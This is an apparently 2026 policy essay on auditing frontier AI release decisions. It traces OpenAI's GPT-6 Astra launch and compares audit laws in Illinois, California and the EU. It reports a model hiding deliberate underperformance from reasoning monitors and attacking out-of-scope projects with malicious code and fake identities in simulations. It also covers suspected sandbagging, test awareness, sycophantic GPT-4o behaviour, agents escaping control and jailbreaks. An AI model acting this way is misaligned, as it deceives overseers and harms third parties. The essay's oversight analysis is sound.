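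The more serious pressure comes from evaluators' interest in future access. Transluce hopes for a larger assessment in 2027, SecureBio may receive more freedom after its current review, and Apollo calls its pilot a first step towards broader rights. Each therefore has a reason to keep its host satisfied, which can affect which redactions it disputes even if nobody threatens it. Bak-Coleman lists this pressure among the problems that AEF-1 cannot address, and no disclosure form could remove it while Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers. If a regulator chose them, as with bank examiners, an evaluator could publish a harsh report without risking its next visit.

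## Tracing a release decision: GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, before Altman promised evaluators employee-like access. Outsiders therefore have to reconstruct the release decision from what the company published that day and in the four weeks before.

OpenAI made the decision under its frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. A model reaches the Critical level for hacking if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. A Critical model needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. These must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, a standard that leaves a great deal to judgement.

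### 7 August: OpenAI cannot rule out the Critical level

OpenAI first disclosed the problem in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The night before, after several days of tests, it had concluded that it could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level. It said it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and had begun monitoring every use of the model as an agent. It also promised to have government agencies and safety organisations test Astra.

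Readers can check only the last of these, because OpenAI later published results from several outside testers. To check the pause, an auditor would ask for a list of the Astra jobs running on 6 August and use computing records to see which stopped. The auditor could use the same records to check a later statement in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) that the company held back a large training run until 28 August.

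She would also want the date of the first worrying score. If that score came a week before OpenAI reached its conclusion, staff may have spent the week using a dangerous model under the old rules.

### 1 September: the Critical designation

In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical level. The strongest evidence came from tests in which OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal and no further advice. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists what Astra had to work with: source code, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents. Astra broke through a browser's defences in 29 hours, but the experts then found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version. Astra adapted its attack and defeated the public version after another 12 hours. In a separate test, it found a way to take full control of a hardened operating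 system within 12 hours.

Irregular, a security company, got a more mixed result. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a test against current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of 226 tasks, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but according to OpenAI, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Both results could be right, because Irregular may have given the model less time or fewer helpers. An auditor would need the transcripts and settings from each test, and would also need to know how OpenAI interpreted "many" well-defended systems, since its own expert tests covered one browser and one operating system.

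This uncertainty matters less because OpenAI chose the stricter classification. An auditor should spend more time on the classifications that exempted Astra from stricter rules. OpenAI judged it to be below Critical in biology and below High, the next level down, in AI research. The biology judgement relied on four tests, three of them new, with thresholds that OpenAI calls preliminary. In one of the new tests, the model predicts how small changes to a human protein affect its function. Astra scored 0.40, below the 0.60 threshold that OpenAI set after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. A dated record would show whether OpenAI chose that threshold before it saw Astra's score.

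These classifications also depend on Astra having tried its best. When OpenAI told it to do badly on a quiz about dangerous knowledge and hide this, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Because Astra was following instructions, the result is evidence that it can hide underperformance, not that it is inclined to. OpenAI still concluded that it probably could not catch such underperformance reliably.

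OpenAI also stated on 1 September that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release, and in the same post described a new round of red-teaming that was still under way. Two days later, it reported in the system card that it had done this work. Making the statement before the testing ended is harmless if the people who approved the release waited for the results, and dated files would show whether they did.

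### 3 September: the release and its conditions

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called Astra a "generational leap" on the day of its release, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI at first let only a small group of testers use the model for advanced hacking work, and planned to extend this access to approved security workers through Daybreak Blue.

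When OpenAI asked Astra to write code proving that a flaw could be exploited, the model completed 2.4% of the tasks in its ordinary configuration and 92% with Daybreak Blue. The safety of the release therefore depends partly on who gets Daybreak Blue access, and an auditor would need the list of approved accounts, the reasons for each approval and the name of whoever can expand the list.

Red-teamers also tested the safeguards for jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to give help it should refuse. Four private firms, unnamed in OpenAI's account of this work, found none that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own red-teamers found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help write exploits, but in much of their testing they had the advantage of seeing Astra's reasoning and the safeguards' internal rules. The firms' failure is therefore weaker evidence that the safeguards work than it first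 appears. OpenAI says it fixed the jailbreaks it found. An auditor needs a record of when staff found each jailbreak, fixed it and tested the fix. A fix dated 4 September would mean that OpenAI had released the model with a known weakness.

On 1 September OpenAI wrote that if its new monitor flagged a task running through the API, the task would stop. The system card gives an important exception. Some API requests carry no lasting identifier, so the monitor cannot link them together or pause the conversation automatically, though it can still alert the customer. Traffic records would show how much of Astra's use consists of such requests, and the decision record should show whether the people who approved the release knew about the exception.

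### What UK AISI found and when OpenAI knew

One outside result is some evidence against OpenAI's claim that Astra is better than its predecessor at staying within its authorised limits. UK AISI simulated difficult hacking challenges in which someone appeared to have left internet access on by accident. Other AI models stood in for the internet, so Astra could not reach any real system.

In some runs, Astra attacked open-source software projects that were outside its task. It wrote malicious code, invented false identities, and made useful contributions first to win the developers' trust. OpenAI reports such behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The model often considered that the environment might be simulated, and UK AISI did not know how much this affected Astra's actions.

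On 28 September The Next Web reported a higher figure from UK AISI. With OpenAI's anti-hacking filters off, a pre-release version of Astra completed an unrequested attack of this kind in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI had also turned off the filters in its July tests, which OpenAI says is done to measure a model's underlying ability. The 29.2% figure does not show how often the released product would do the same.

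OpenAI appears to have had some of these results before the release. The system card dated 3 September includes the figure of 60 in 499, and its change log does not list the figure as a later addition. OpenAI keeps that log, so a copy of the card saved by someone else on the day would be stronger proof. The card's account of UK AISI's tests does not include the 29.2% figure. The public record does not show whether OpenAI knew that figure by 3 September, or whether the people who approved the release had seen either figure. UK AISI's messages to OpenAI and the papers given to those people would settle both questions.

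Either finding could have failed to reach OpenAI's leaders. On release day, OpenAI published a seven-point summary, *Safety overview* (2026). It includes some bad news, such as Astra's greater ability to evade monitoring, but omits UK AISI's finding. If the leaders received a similar summary, they may have approved the release without knowing about the simulated attacks.

### What a decision record should contain

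OpenAI describes the final steps in two sentences. Staff wrote an internal Safeguards Report, which contains details that could help attackers. The report informed a recommendation from OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group and the leadership's decision that the safeguards were sufficient. The table compares what OpenAI has published about the decision with what an auditor would need.

| Part of the record | What OpenAI has published | What an auditor would ask for |
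|---|---|---|
| Model version | Descriptions such as "near-final" for the version Apollo Research tested | An identifier for the released version and for each version tested |
| Test results | Scores and short descriptions | Transcripts, settings and any excluded runs |
| Safeguard tests | Results for the model and its filters | The full Safeguards Report and the red-team logs behind it |
| Advice | That the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation | Its text, date and authors, and the papers the group read |
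| Dissent | Nothing about objections within the group | Each objection and the answer to it |
| Sign-off | That "leadership" made the decision | Names, and the date and time of approval |
| Conditions | Limits on access for advanced hacking work | The exact limits, and who may relax them |
| Later changes | A change log with six entries by 29 September | Every earlier version of the card, and any new decisions |

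The time of approval matters because OpenAI published three documents about Astra's safety in three days. An auditor should be able to tell whether the leaders approved the release before or after the last test result arrived.

Later changes can affect the decision in two ways. First, a company may find that a number was wrong. On 22 September OpenAI corrected Astra's health scores because it had set up the tests incorrectly. It had also removed a chart from another section on 9 September to reduce confusion, so an auditor would need the original card to see what readers saw on release day. Second, the company may use the model in a new way. On 29 September OpenAI added an appendix about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. An agent that works all day without supervision carries different risks from a chatbot, so an auditor would look for a second decision covering these agents and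 check whether the Safety Advisory Group had advised on it.

### Why the record must include dissent

OpenAI has already publicly described a release in which it gave favourable numbers more weight than people's doubts. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

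OpenAI explained the decision in a May 2025 post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The update had done well in standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for flattery, so the testers had no score to weigh against the good results. OpenAI released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

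A file with only the test results would have made the update look safe. A useful entry would record what each tester noticed, whom they told and what answer they got. Even "felt slightly off" would have been worth recording, because if several testers independently report the same vague unease, they may have found something the tests don't measure. Financial audit rules already require something similar.

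A decision record could also show when a concern first arose. After the Astra release, Transformer, a publication about AI policy, reported that Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, was "very worried" that the model was deliberately doing badly on safety tasks it disliked. This was one employee's publicly expressed suspicion. The public cannot tell whether he raised it before 3 September, in which case the record should contain a reply, or began to worry only after the release, in which case nobody ignored him.

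Employees may object less often if they know that an auditor, a journalist or a court may later read their objections. The company could give auditors the objections without names and keep the names in a separate file, as long as auditors could still interview the people who objected. Some staff would still keep quiet, but if the record left out objections altogether, everyone would appear to have agreed.

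### A decision not to release

On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

A shelved model usually has no system card, so it can leave little public evidence even if the company's internal file is detailed. An auditor needs that file as much as the one for Astra, because if she sees only approvals, she cannot tell whether the committee ever refuses a release. Her audit population should be every release the company considered, and she could check that none are missing by comparing the committee's agendas with the list of models that staff prepared for release.

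She could then check whether OpenAI applied the same rule to both models, since Astra also went outside its scope in some of UK AISI's simulations and OpenAI released it. There may be a good reason for the difference, such as GPT-6.1 Astra failing more often or failing tests that Astra passed. OpenAI may also have become more cautious during September. The auditor would compare the two models' scores on the same test, along with the reasons the committee gave at the time. She would have to check that the test had not changed between the two decisions, because on 22 September OpenAI published scores from slightly updated versions of several alignment tests.

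Withholding a model from release does not remove the risk it poses inside the company, as the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face attack showed. The record of a decision not to release should therefore state whether staff may still use the model, for what purposes and under which safeguards. It should also state what must change before release. Otherwise, if the model were released three months later under a new name, nobody could tell whether the company had fixed the problem.

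### Safety cases and the risk of arguing backwards

A safety case is one way to organise this evidence. It starts with a claim that a system is safe enough for a stated use, divides that claim into smaller ones and links each to evidence and assumptions. An auditor can then see which evidence supports each part of the conclusion, and what would follow if that evidence proved wrong. A reader of a system card, by contrast, may find dozens of scores without learning which ones the decision depended on.

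OpenAI did not publish its argument for Astra in this form, but its documents contain enough to sketch part of it. The main claim is that the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. Two of the smaller claims are that Astra will rarely take harmful actions on its own initiative and that monitors will catch such actions if it does.

The second claim is weaker for Astra than for earlier models. OpenAI reports that Astra reveals less of its misbehaviour in its written reasoning, although monitors that also saw its actions did much better in several tests. OpenAI was still willing to release Astra because it had behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol in alignment tests. The argument therefore depends more on the first claim.

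The evidence for that claim is hard to interpret because Astra often recognises a test. Apollo Research had three days with the model and found that, at the highest reasoning setting, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 50.6% of samples. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence either way. OpenAI's replay of 54,218 real tasks from its own staff partly addresses this problem. It produced 34 serious flags for Astra, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model showed signs of recognising a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This supports the claim that Astra behaves better than its predecessor at ordinary office work, but it is weaker evidence about difficult hacking tasks like those UK AISI simulated. A safety case would have to address UK AISI's result at this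 point in the argument, and a reader would notice if it were missing.

People can write a safety case after they have decided what it should conclude, which is a serious weakness of the format. An author who knows the release date is already set will look for evidence that the model is safe and explain away the rest. The finished document may contain no false statements and still be little use as a check on the decision. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether this happened with Astra, but there is reason to investigate, because OpenAI said on 1 September that the safeguards were good enough, before a round of red-teaming had finished.

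The best protection is a dated record of which results would stop a release. A company can write this down before testing begins and give an outsider a hash of the document. If it later changes a threshold, the auditor can compare the two versions and ask why. OpenAI has said it will not accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model is aligned, but the card does not state the limit. Unless OpenAI sets that limit before it tests its next model, the people who want to release the model can choose a limit that it passes.

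OpenAI discussed safety cases for training in a September 2026 post. Dates matter just as much for these safety cases, because one written after a training run ends cannot prevent harm during the run.

A company can also assign someone to argue against release, with access to the same evidence and no bonus that depends on the launch. That person's objections belong in the file next to the safety case, along with its authors' answers. If the file contains several drafts of the safety case, an auditor can see whether the objections changed the conclusion or only its wording.

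## Laws that require audits and records

When OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, no American state required it to show an outside auditor the records behind the decision. Illinois will be the first to do so, under the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which its governor signed on 6 July 2026. California and New York had already passed laws on large AI developers, but those laws rely on what developers write about themselves, according to the law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). Illinois went further by requiring developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

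### Who has to be audited in Illinois

The audit duty in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to a "large frontier developer". The company must have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. It and its affiliates must also have had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A bank that builds products on another company's model is not covered, whatever its revenue. A start-up that trains a model above the computing threshold but falls below the revenue threshold must publish some information and report serious incidents, but doesn't need an auditor.

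The law covers only catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The GPT-4o update that flattered users would almost certainly fall outside this definition, so an Illinois auditor would have no reason to examine why OpenAI overrode its testers' doubts.

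### What the auditor has to examine

From 1 January 2028, each large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain, among other things, how the company sets and tests its danger thresholds, how it reviews the results before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company, and how it uses outside evaluators. The annual audits begin on the same date or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later.

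The auditor checks whether the company complied with the section of the Act that contains these duties. As in a SOC 2 examination, the company writes part of the standard it has to meet. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to add extra safeguards to any model that can break into a well-defended network without human help. The auditor has to find out whether staff tested for this ability, reviewed the result before release and added the safeguards if the model crossed the threshold. She does not have to decide whether the threshold was low enough.

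The same section bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which could lead an auditor to examine the evidence in much more depth. If a company reports in a system card that a model broke into three of twenty practice networks but leaves out six worse runs, the auditor should ask whether the card was misleading. The ban does not apply to a statement that was reasonable and made in good faith, so the auditor would need records of what the card's writers knew about those runs.

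A different section of the Act requires developers to tell the state about a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred. The auditor would examine the company's procedures for identifying incidents, because the framework must cover them, but the Act does not require her to check that the company reported every incident.

The definition of an incident is also narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls can count without an injury, but only if the deception shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased and happened outside a test designed to elicit it. The attack on Hugging Face, which arose from a hacking test and is not known to have injured anyone, might not have qualified.

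### What the auditor can see and keep

The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety, and must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Detailed standards with a very similar name exist for financial auditing, but not for AI safety auditing.

Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. If Anthropic still owns part of Goodfire, this rule would prevent Goodfire from auditing Anthropic, though not OpenAI. The developer can pay the auditor, provided the fee doesn't depend on the result. The Illinois General Assembly did not define "financial interest", and it set no waiting period for people who used to work for the developer. The auditor must describe its procedures for handling conflicts of interest and list any conflicts on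 its team.

The auditor has a right to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the Act. This should cover decision records, test results and red-team logs if the company's compliance depends on them. The Act does not mention interviews with staff or access to the model itself. An auditor could insist on both as part of best practice, but a reluctant company could argue that staff are not "materials".

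To protect trade secrets or security, the company may make the auditor work on its premises and may restrict her from taking notes or copying, keeping or removing documents. Some of these limits are sensible for a transcript that explains how to defeat a safeguard. If a company applied all of them to every document, she could not build the kind of file that accounting rules require. She could at least ask to record the hash of each document she reads, so she could later prove which version she saw.

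The more serious gap is that the Act sets no retention period for the developer's own transcripts, excluded runs, red-team logs or release-meeting minutes. The company must keep the full audit report for as long as a model is deployed plus five years, and must keep anything it redacts from a published document for five years. It could test a model in March 2028, delete the transcripts in June and tell the auditor in November that they no longer exist, without breaking either rule. But if the company had promised in its framework to keep the transcripts, deleting them would violate the framework, and the auditor could report it.

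### Publication and penalties

The auditor has to report whether the company substantially complied, describe and explain any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls. The report also has to describe the audit's methods and the kinds of information the auditor reviewed, but it does not have to list information the auditor requested and did not receive.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. The company makes the redactions itself and may remove information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy. If either of them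 obtains the auditor's working papers, journalists cannot get them through a freedom of information request.

A company that skips the audit, makes a banned statement or fails to follow its own framework can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue. For the smallest company the law covers, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, which is probably less than the cost of delaying a major release by a day. The prospect of a public report that it broke its own safety rules may therefore deter a company more than the fine.

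### Missing audits: the example of New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks people for hiring or promotion. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool.

In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants.

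That left 373 employers without a published audit, but the researchers could not conclude that these employers had broken the law. Local Law 144 applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its own tool does. An employer with no audit on its website might use no such software, might have decided that its recruiters make the real decisions, or might be ignoring the law, and a visitor to the website cannot tell which. The researchers called this "null compliance". They had counted the audits but did not know how many employers the law covered, so they could not calculate a compliance rate.

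Illinois has partly avoided this problem. From January 2027, large developers must file a disclosure statement with the emergency management agency, which publishes a list of the companies that have filed. If a company on that list has published no audit by 2029, readers will know which company to ask about it. But a company that crossed the computing threshold and did not file would be missing from both the list and the audits, and outsiders rarely know how much computing a model took. The agency can fine such a company $1,000 a day.

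### Who may call themselves an auditor in California

California has regulated AI auditors but does not require developers to hire them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, and AB 1405 became law the same day. Both laws apply to audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law.

From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone who carries out such an audit to register with the state's Government Operations Agency. According to the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), registered auditors must not audit work they helped to design or run, or seek or negotiate a job with the company during the audit. Their firms must not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company in a role with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. These rules would exclude an evaluator in the position of the METR researcher who discussed a job with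 Anthropic.

Earlier versions of the bill would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. Legislators removed that rule, so an auditor who has not discussed employment with the company can accept an offer the day after signing the report. This is a weakness, because an auditor who hopes for an offer can be lenient without ever mentioning a job.

AB 1405 has better rules on evidence than the Illinois law. The auditor's report must describe anything in the audit's scope that the auditor did not assess, and any material gaps in the evidence, systems or access provided. The auditor must also keep the report, and the documentation needed to show the basis of its results, for at least ten years. But the auditor delivers the report to the company, and AB 1405 does not require the company to publish it.

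Licensed accountants can meet the rules on reports and independence by following their existing professional standards, including the AICPA's. This avoids giving them two sets of rules, but it also means an accountant could satisfy the law with a report written in the SOC 2 style. The AICPA requires professional competence, and an accounting firm would need AI specialists to judge whether a hacking test was good enough to show what a model can do.

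SB 813 creates a separate status, the "independent verification organization". By 1 January 2028 the Government Operations Agency must publish the criteria an auditor must meet to earn it. The agency must consider whether the organisation can assess an AI system's risks, has enough technical experts and is not controlled by the company it assesses. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must also set up a procedure for suspending or ending an organisation's status, and must consider failure to keep adequate documentation as one of the grounds.

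Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, described it in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* as a "first-in-the-nation framework" for independent assessments of AI risk. The final law explicitly does not require any developer to use the organisations that carry out these assessments.

An earlier version of the bill gave developers a strong reason to get audited. If a certified model injured someone, courts would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise (bill history in CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). Under the final law, an audit is relevant to such a case but does not settle it. Removing the presumption took away the main commercial reason to pay for an audit, but it was wise because there is no agreement yet on what an AI safety audit should test, and a weak certificate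 could have protected a careless company.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Audits from 2028 | Compulsory registration from 2029 | State publishes its criteria by 2028 |
| Must developers have an audit? | Yes, every year, if they are large enough | No | No |
| Expertise | Demonstrated competence, including experience with frontier safety experts | The team must together have the skills the audit needs | The state considers whether staff have enough technical expertise |
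| Independence | No financial interest on either side; fee cannot depend on the result | No relationship likely to impair independence; limits on past jobs and job talks | The state considers freedom from the company's control; fee cannot depend on the result |
| Records | Developer keeps the full report while a model is deployed plus 5 years, and redacted information for 5 years | Auditor keeps the report and its supporting documentation for 10 years | Organisation keeps what it redacts from its annual report for 5 years |
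| Reader of the audit report | The public, with redactions | The company | No rule |

The table omits New York's RAISE Act because most of the rows would be blank for it. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires large developers to disclose their safety practices. However, Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* confirms that neither the act nor SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier developers, requires an independent audit.

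### Records and powers in the European Union

European rules come closer to requiring the records that the American laws leave out. The EU's AI Act sets duties for companies that supply the most capable general-purpose models, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) describes one way to meet those duties. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show the European Commission that they comply in some other adequate way.

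The Code's Safety and Security chapter requires signatories to keep, for at least ten years after putting a model on the market, detailed descriptions of its architecture, evaluations, evaluation results and safeguards. They must also keep track of the main decisions in their risk assessment and the reasons for them, which is close to the decision record an auditor would want for Astra. However, a company could keep descriptions of its evaluations without keeping transcripts of the runs.

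To address part of this problem, the chapter requires signatories to include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation in the report they send to the Commission's AI Office for each model. Five samples can show what the test looked like but are too few to check it. By the formula from the payroll example, five faultless transcripts are consistent with faults in up to 45% of the rest, so the office would need to use its right to ask for more before relying on a score.

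The chapter also requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, unless the new model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or the signatory searched early for qualified evaluators and could not find any. The second exception was reasonable when there were few such evaluators, but signatories may use it as an excuse as the number grows.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models. It can demand documents and information from a developer. If those are not enough to establish whether the developer complies, or if the Commission is investigating a serious risk, it can test the model, with access through an API or to the source code. The Commission can run the tests itself or appoint independent experts, and the developer doesn't choose the examiner, the questions or the date.

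A developer that refuses a demand or gives misleading information can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million. Illinois could fine the same company $1 million for a first violation.

### A promise and a bill

The signatories of the White House Accord of September 2026 have promised to hire an external auditor by 31 December. The accord is not a law, and a company that misses the date faces no penalty under it comparable to those in Illinois or the EU.

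The federal FRONTIER Act would make a similar promise mandatory. The bill has bipartisan support and would require the largest AI companies to submit their models to independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. In mid-September, while the bill was before Congress, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told lawmakers that the company supported parts of it. OpenAI had backed state laws before, but never a federal requirement for outside assessment.

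If Congress passed the bill, the Illinois audit might become unnecessary for many companies. Illinois will accept compliance with federal rules in place of its own if the federal rules require audits that are at least as strict or substantially equivalent. A federal audit would have to cover both a developer's assessment of catastrophic risk and its incident reporting. The accord is unlikely to qualify because it requires nothing of a company that decides to leave.

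### California's suit against OpenAI

A state can obtain a company's records without an audit law. In October 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for information. On 16 November he sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court over the attack on Hugging Face.

The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports the state's central allegation that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state claims that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading people about how safely it develops and tests models. The state also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it endangers a considerable number of people.

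AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) explains that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and nobody has published the number of tests they came from.

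The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves. No court has ruled on any of this.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, responded that the suit appears to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. In the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he pointed to OpenAI's stronger safeguards and the technical and independent reports it had published. Bonta alleges that the true extent of the violations is unknown because of OpenAI's "lack of transparency". The reports are unusually detailed, but OpenAI chose the period that the outside investigators studied and could redact what they wrote.

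OpenAI would have much less control over discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand evidence from the other. The state's lawyers can ask for documents and written answers, and question witnesses under oath. If OpenAI refuses without a good legal reason, the judge can order it to comply and punish it if it still refuses.

The state could use these powers to demand records that the August investigation did not cover, including the 27 June alert about the agents' message board and the on-call staff's notes on it. It could also ask whoever restarted the hacking tests on 7 July what they had known about that alert. An Illinois auditor could ask the same question but could not make anyone answer under oath.

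Discovery is still a poor substitute for an audit, because an auditor draws a representative sample while a lawyer looks for documents that help one side. Bonta's team has a strong incentive to find the worst message an OpenAI engineer sent in June, and OpenAI's lawyers will look for the most careful one. Together they may establish in detail what happened on 27 June without showing whether OpenAI usually handles alerts well.

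The public may also see little of what the state finds. Lawyers can withhold confidential legal advice, and a judge can keep trade secrets and dangerous technical details out of the public file. A settlement could end the case before most of the evidence is heard in court. An Illinois developer, by contrast, has to publish at least a redacted report every year, even if nothing has gone wrong.

A lawsuit protects records better in one respect, because once a company expects to be sued, it generally has to stop deleting documents that may be relevant, including through automatic cleanup. A court can punish it if it doesn't. But this duty doesn't help with anything the company deleted earlier. If OpenAI's software had routinely erased the logs of interrupted tests in May, before anyone knew about the attack, OpenAI couldn't produce them in November even if the state demanded them and the judge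 ordered it to.

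## SOC 2 procedures applied to one AI safety claim

An auditor working under the Illinois law would have to turn a developer's statements into facts she could check. A hypothetical statement might be "Model M was tested before release, did not reach our cyber threshold, and was approved under our policy."

Under the imaginary developer's policy, a model reaches the cyber threshold if it breaks into at least six of twenty practice networks. Staff tested Model M between 4 and 8 May, and it broke into three. The policy also requires the head of safety and the chief executive to approve every release. Both approved Model M, and the company released it on 20 May.

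The auditor splits the statement into three parts and plans how to use the four SOC 2 procedures on each.

| Part of the claim | Inquiry | Observation | Inspection | Reperformance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company tested Model M before release | Ask which version the team tested and what changed afterwards | Watch an engineer release an update | Compare the dates and recorded hashes of the tested and released versions | Recalculate both hashes |
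| The model stayed below the threshold | Ask which runs the team left out, and why | Watch the team set up and score a test | Read the test plan, transcripts and computing records | Rescore the transcripts and repeat some tests |
| The company approved the release under its policy | Ask the approvers what they read and who objected | Attend a release meeting | Check the names, times and objections in the decision record | Apply the policy to the papers the approvers had |

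### Testing before release

The dates support the claim, but the auditor also has to establish that the company released the model it tested. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) lists a cryptographic comparison of the tested and released versions as one possible check.

When the auditor compares the hashes, they differ. An engineer explains that the team trained the model further on 12 May because it was refusing too many harmless requests. The auditor treats this like the late approval at the payroll service. The policy requires a new test after any "material" change, so she looks for a record of who decided that this change was not material, and when. If there is no record, she reports an exception, even if the change did no harm.

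If the accountant finds a signed note from 13 May, the company followed its procedure, but its decision may still have been wrong. A model that refuses less often may also refuse fewer hacking commands, and so break into more networks. She would need a hacking specialist on her team to judge that risk.

Checks on access rights need almost no adaptation. The auditor obtains a list of the accounts that can release a model or delete test logs and compares it with the list of current staff. An account that still works two months after its owner left is a fault, just as it would be at a payroll service.

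### The score and the missing runs

As in the earlier example of the practice networks, the twenty transcripts support the reported score, but the computing records show twenty-six runs. Crash reports account for three of the six extra runs. The other three were second attempts at networks where the reported attempt had failed. Their transcripts no longer exist because the storage system deletes files after 30 days unless someone marks them to keep.

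If the model succeeded in all three of those runs, it broke into six networks and reached the threshold. The auditor therefore cannot confirm this part of the claim, although every file she has supports it. Gomez and colleagues describe a hypothetical finding of the same type, in which a company deletes incident data on its normal schedule before anyone has investigated, and rate it as a medium risk. The finding deserves a higher rating for Model M because the deleted files could reverse the result.

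The company could test the May version of the model on the three networks again. If the model failed on all three, that would be reassuring, but it would not show what happened the first time, because a model can fail on one attempt and succeed on the next.

### The approval

SOC 2 methods suit approvals best because the company wrote the rule in advance, each approval should leave a dated record, and an auditor can notice a missing signature without understanding hacking. Here, both approvers signed at 09:40 on 20 May, before the release at 14:00.

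An auditor may find these records harder to get than the technical ones. ITPro reports that OpenAI says it gives its outside assessors model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems and technical documentation. That list does not include approvals or the minutes of release meetings.

Gomez and colleagues suggest two checks that go further than signatures: whether the developer released any model despite an unresolved objection, and whether its safety framework has ever stopped or changed a release. If the developer has approved fifteen models in a row without changing anything, the models may all have been safe, or the framework may never have constrained anyone.

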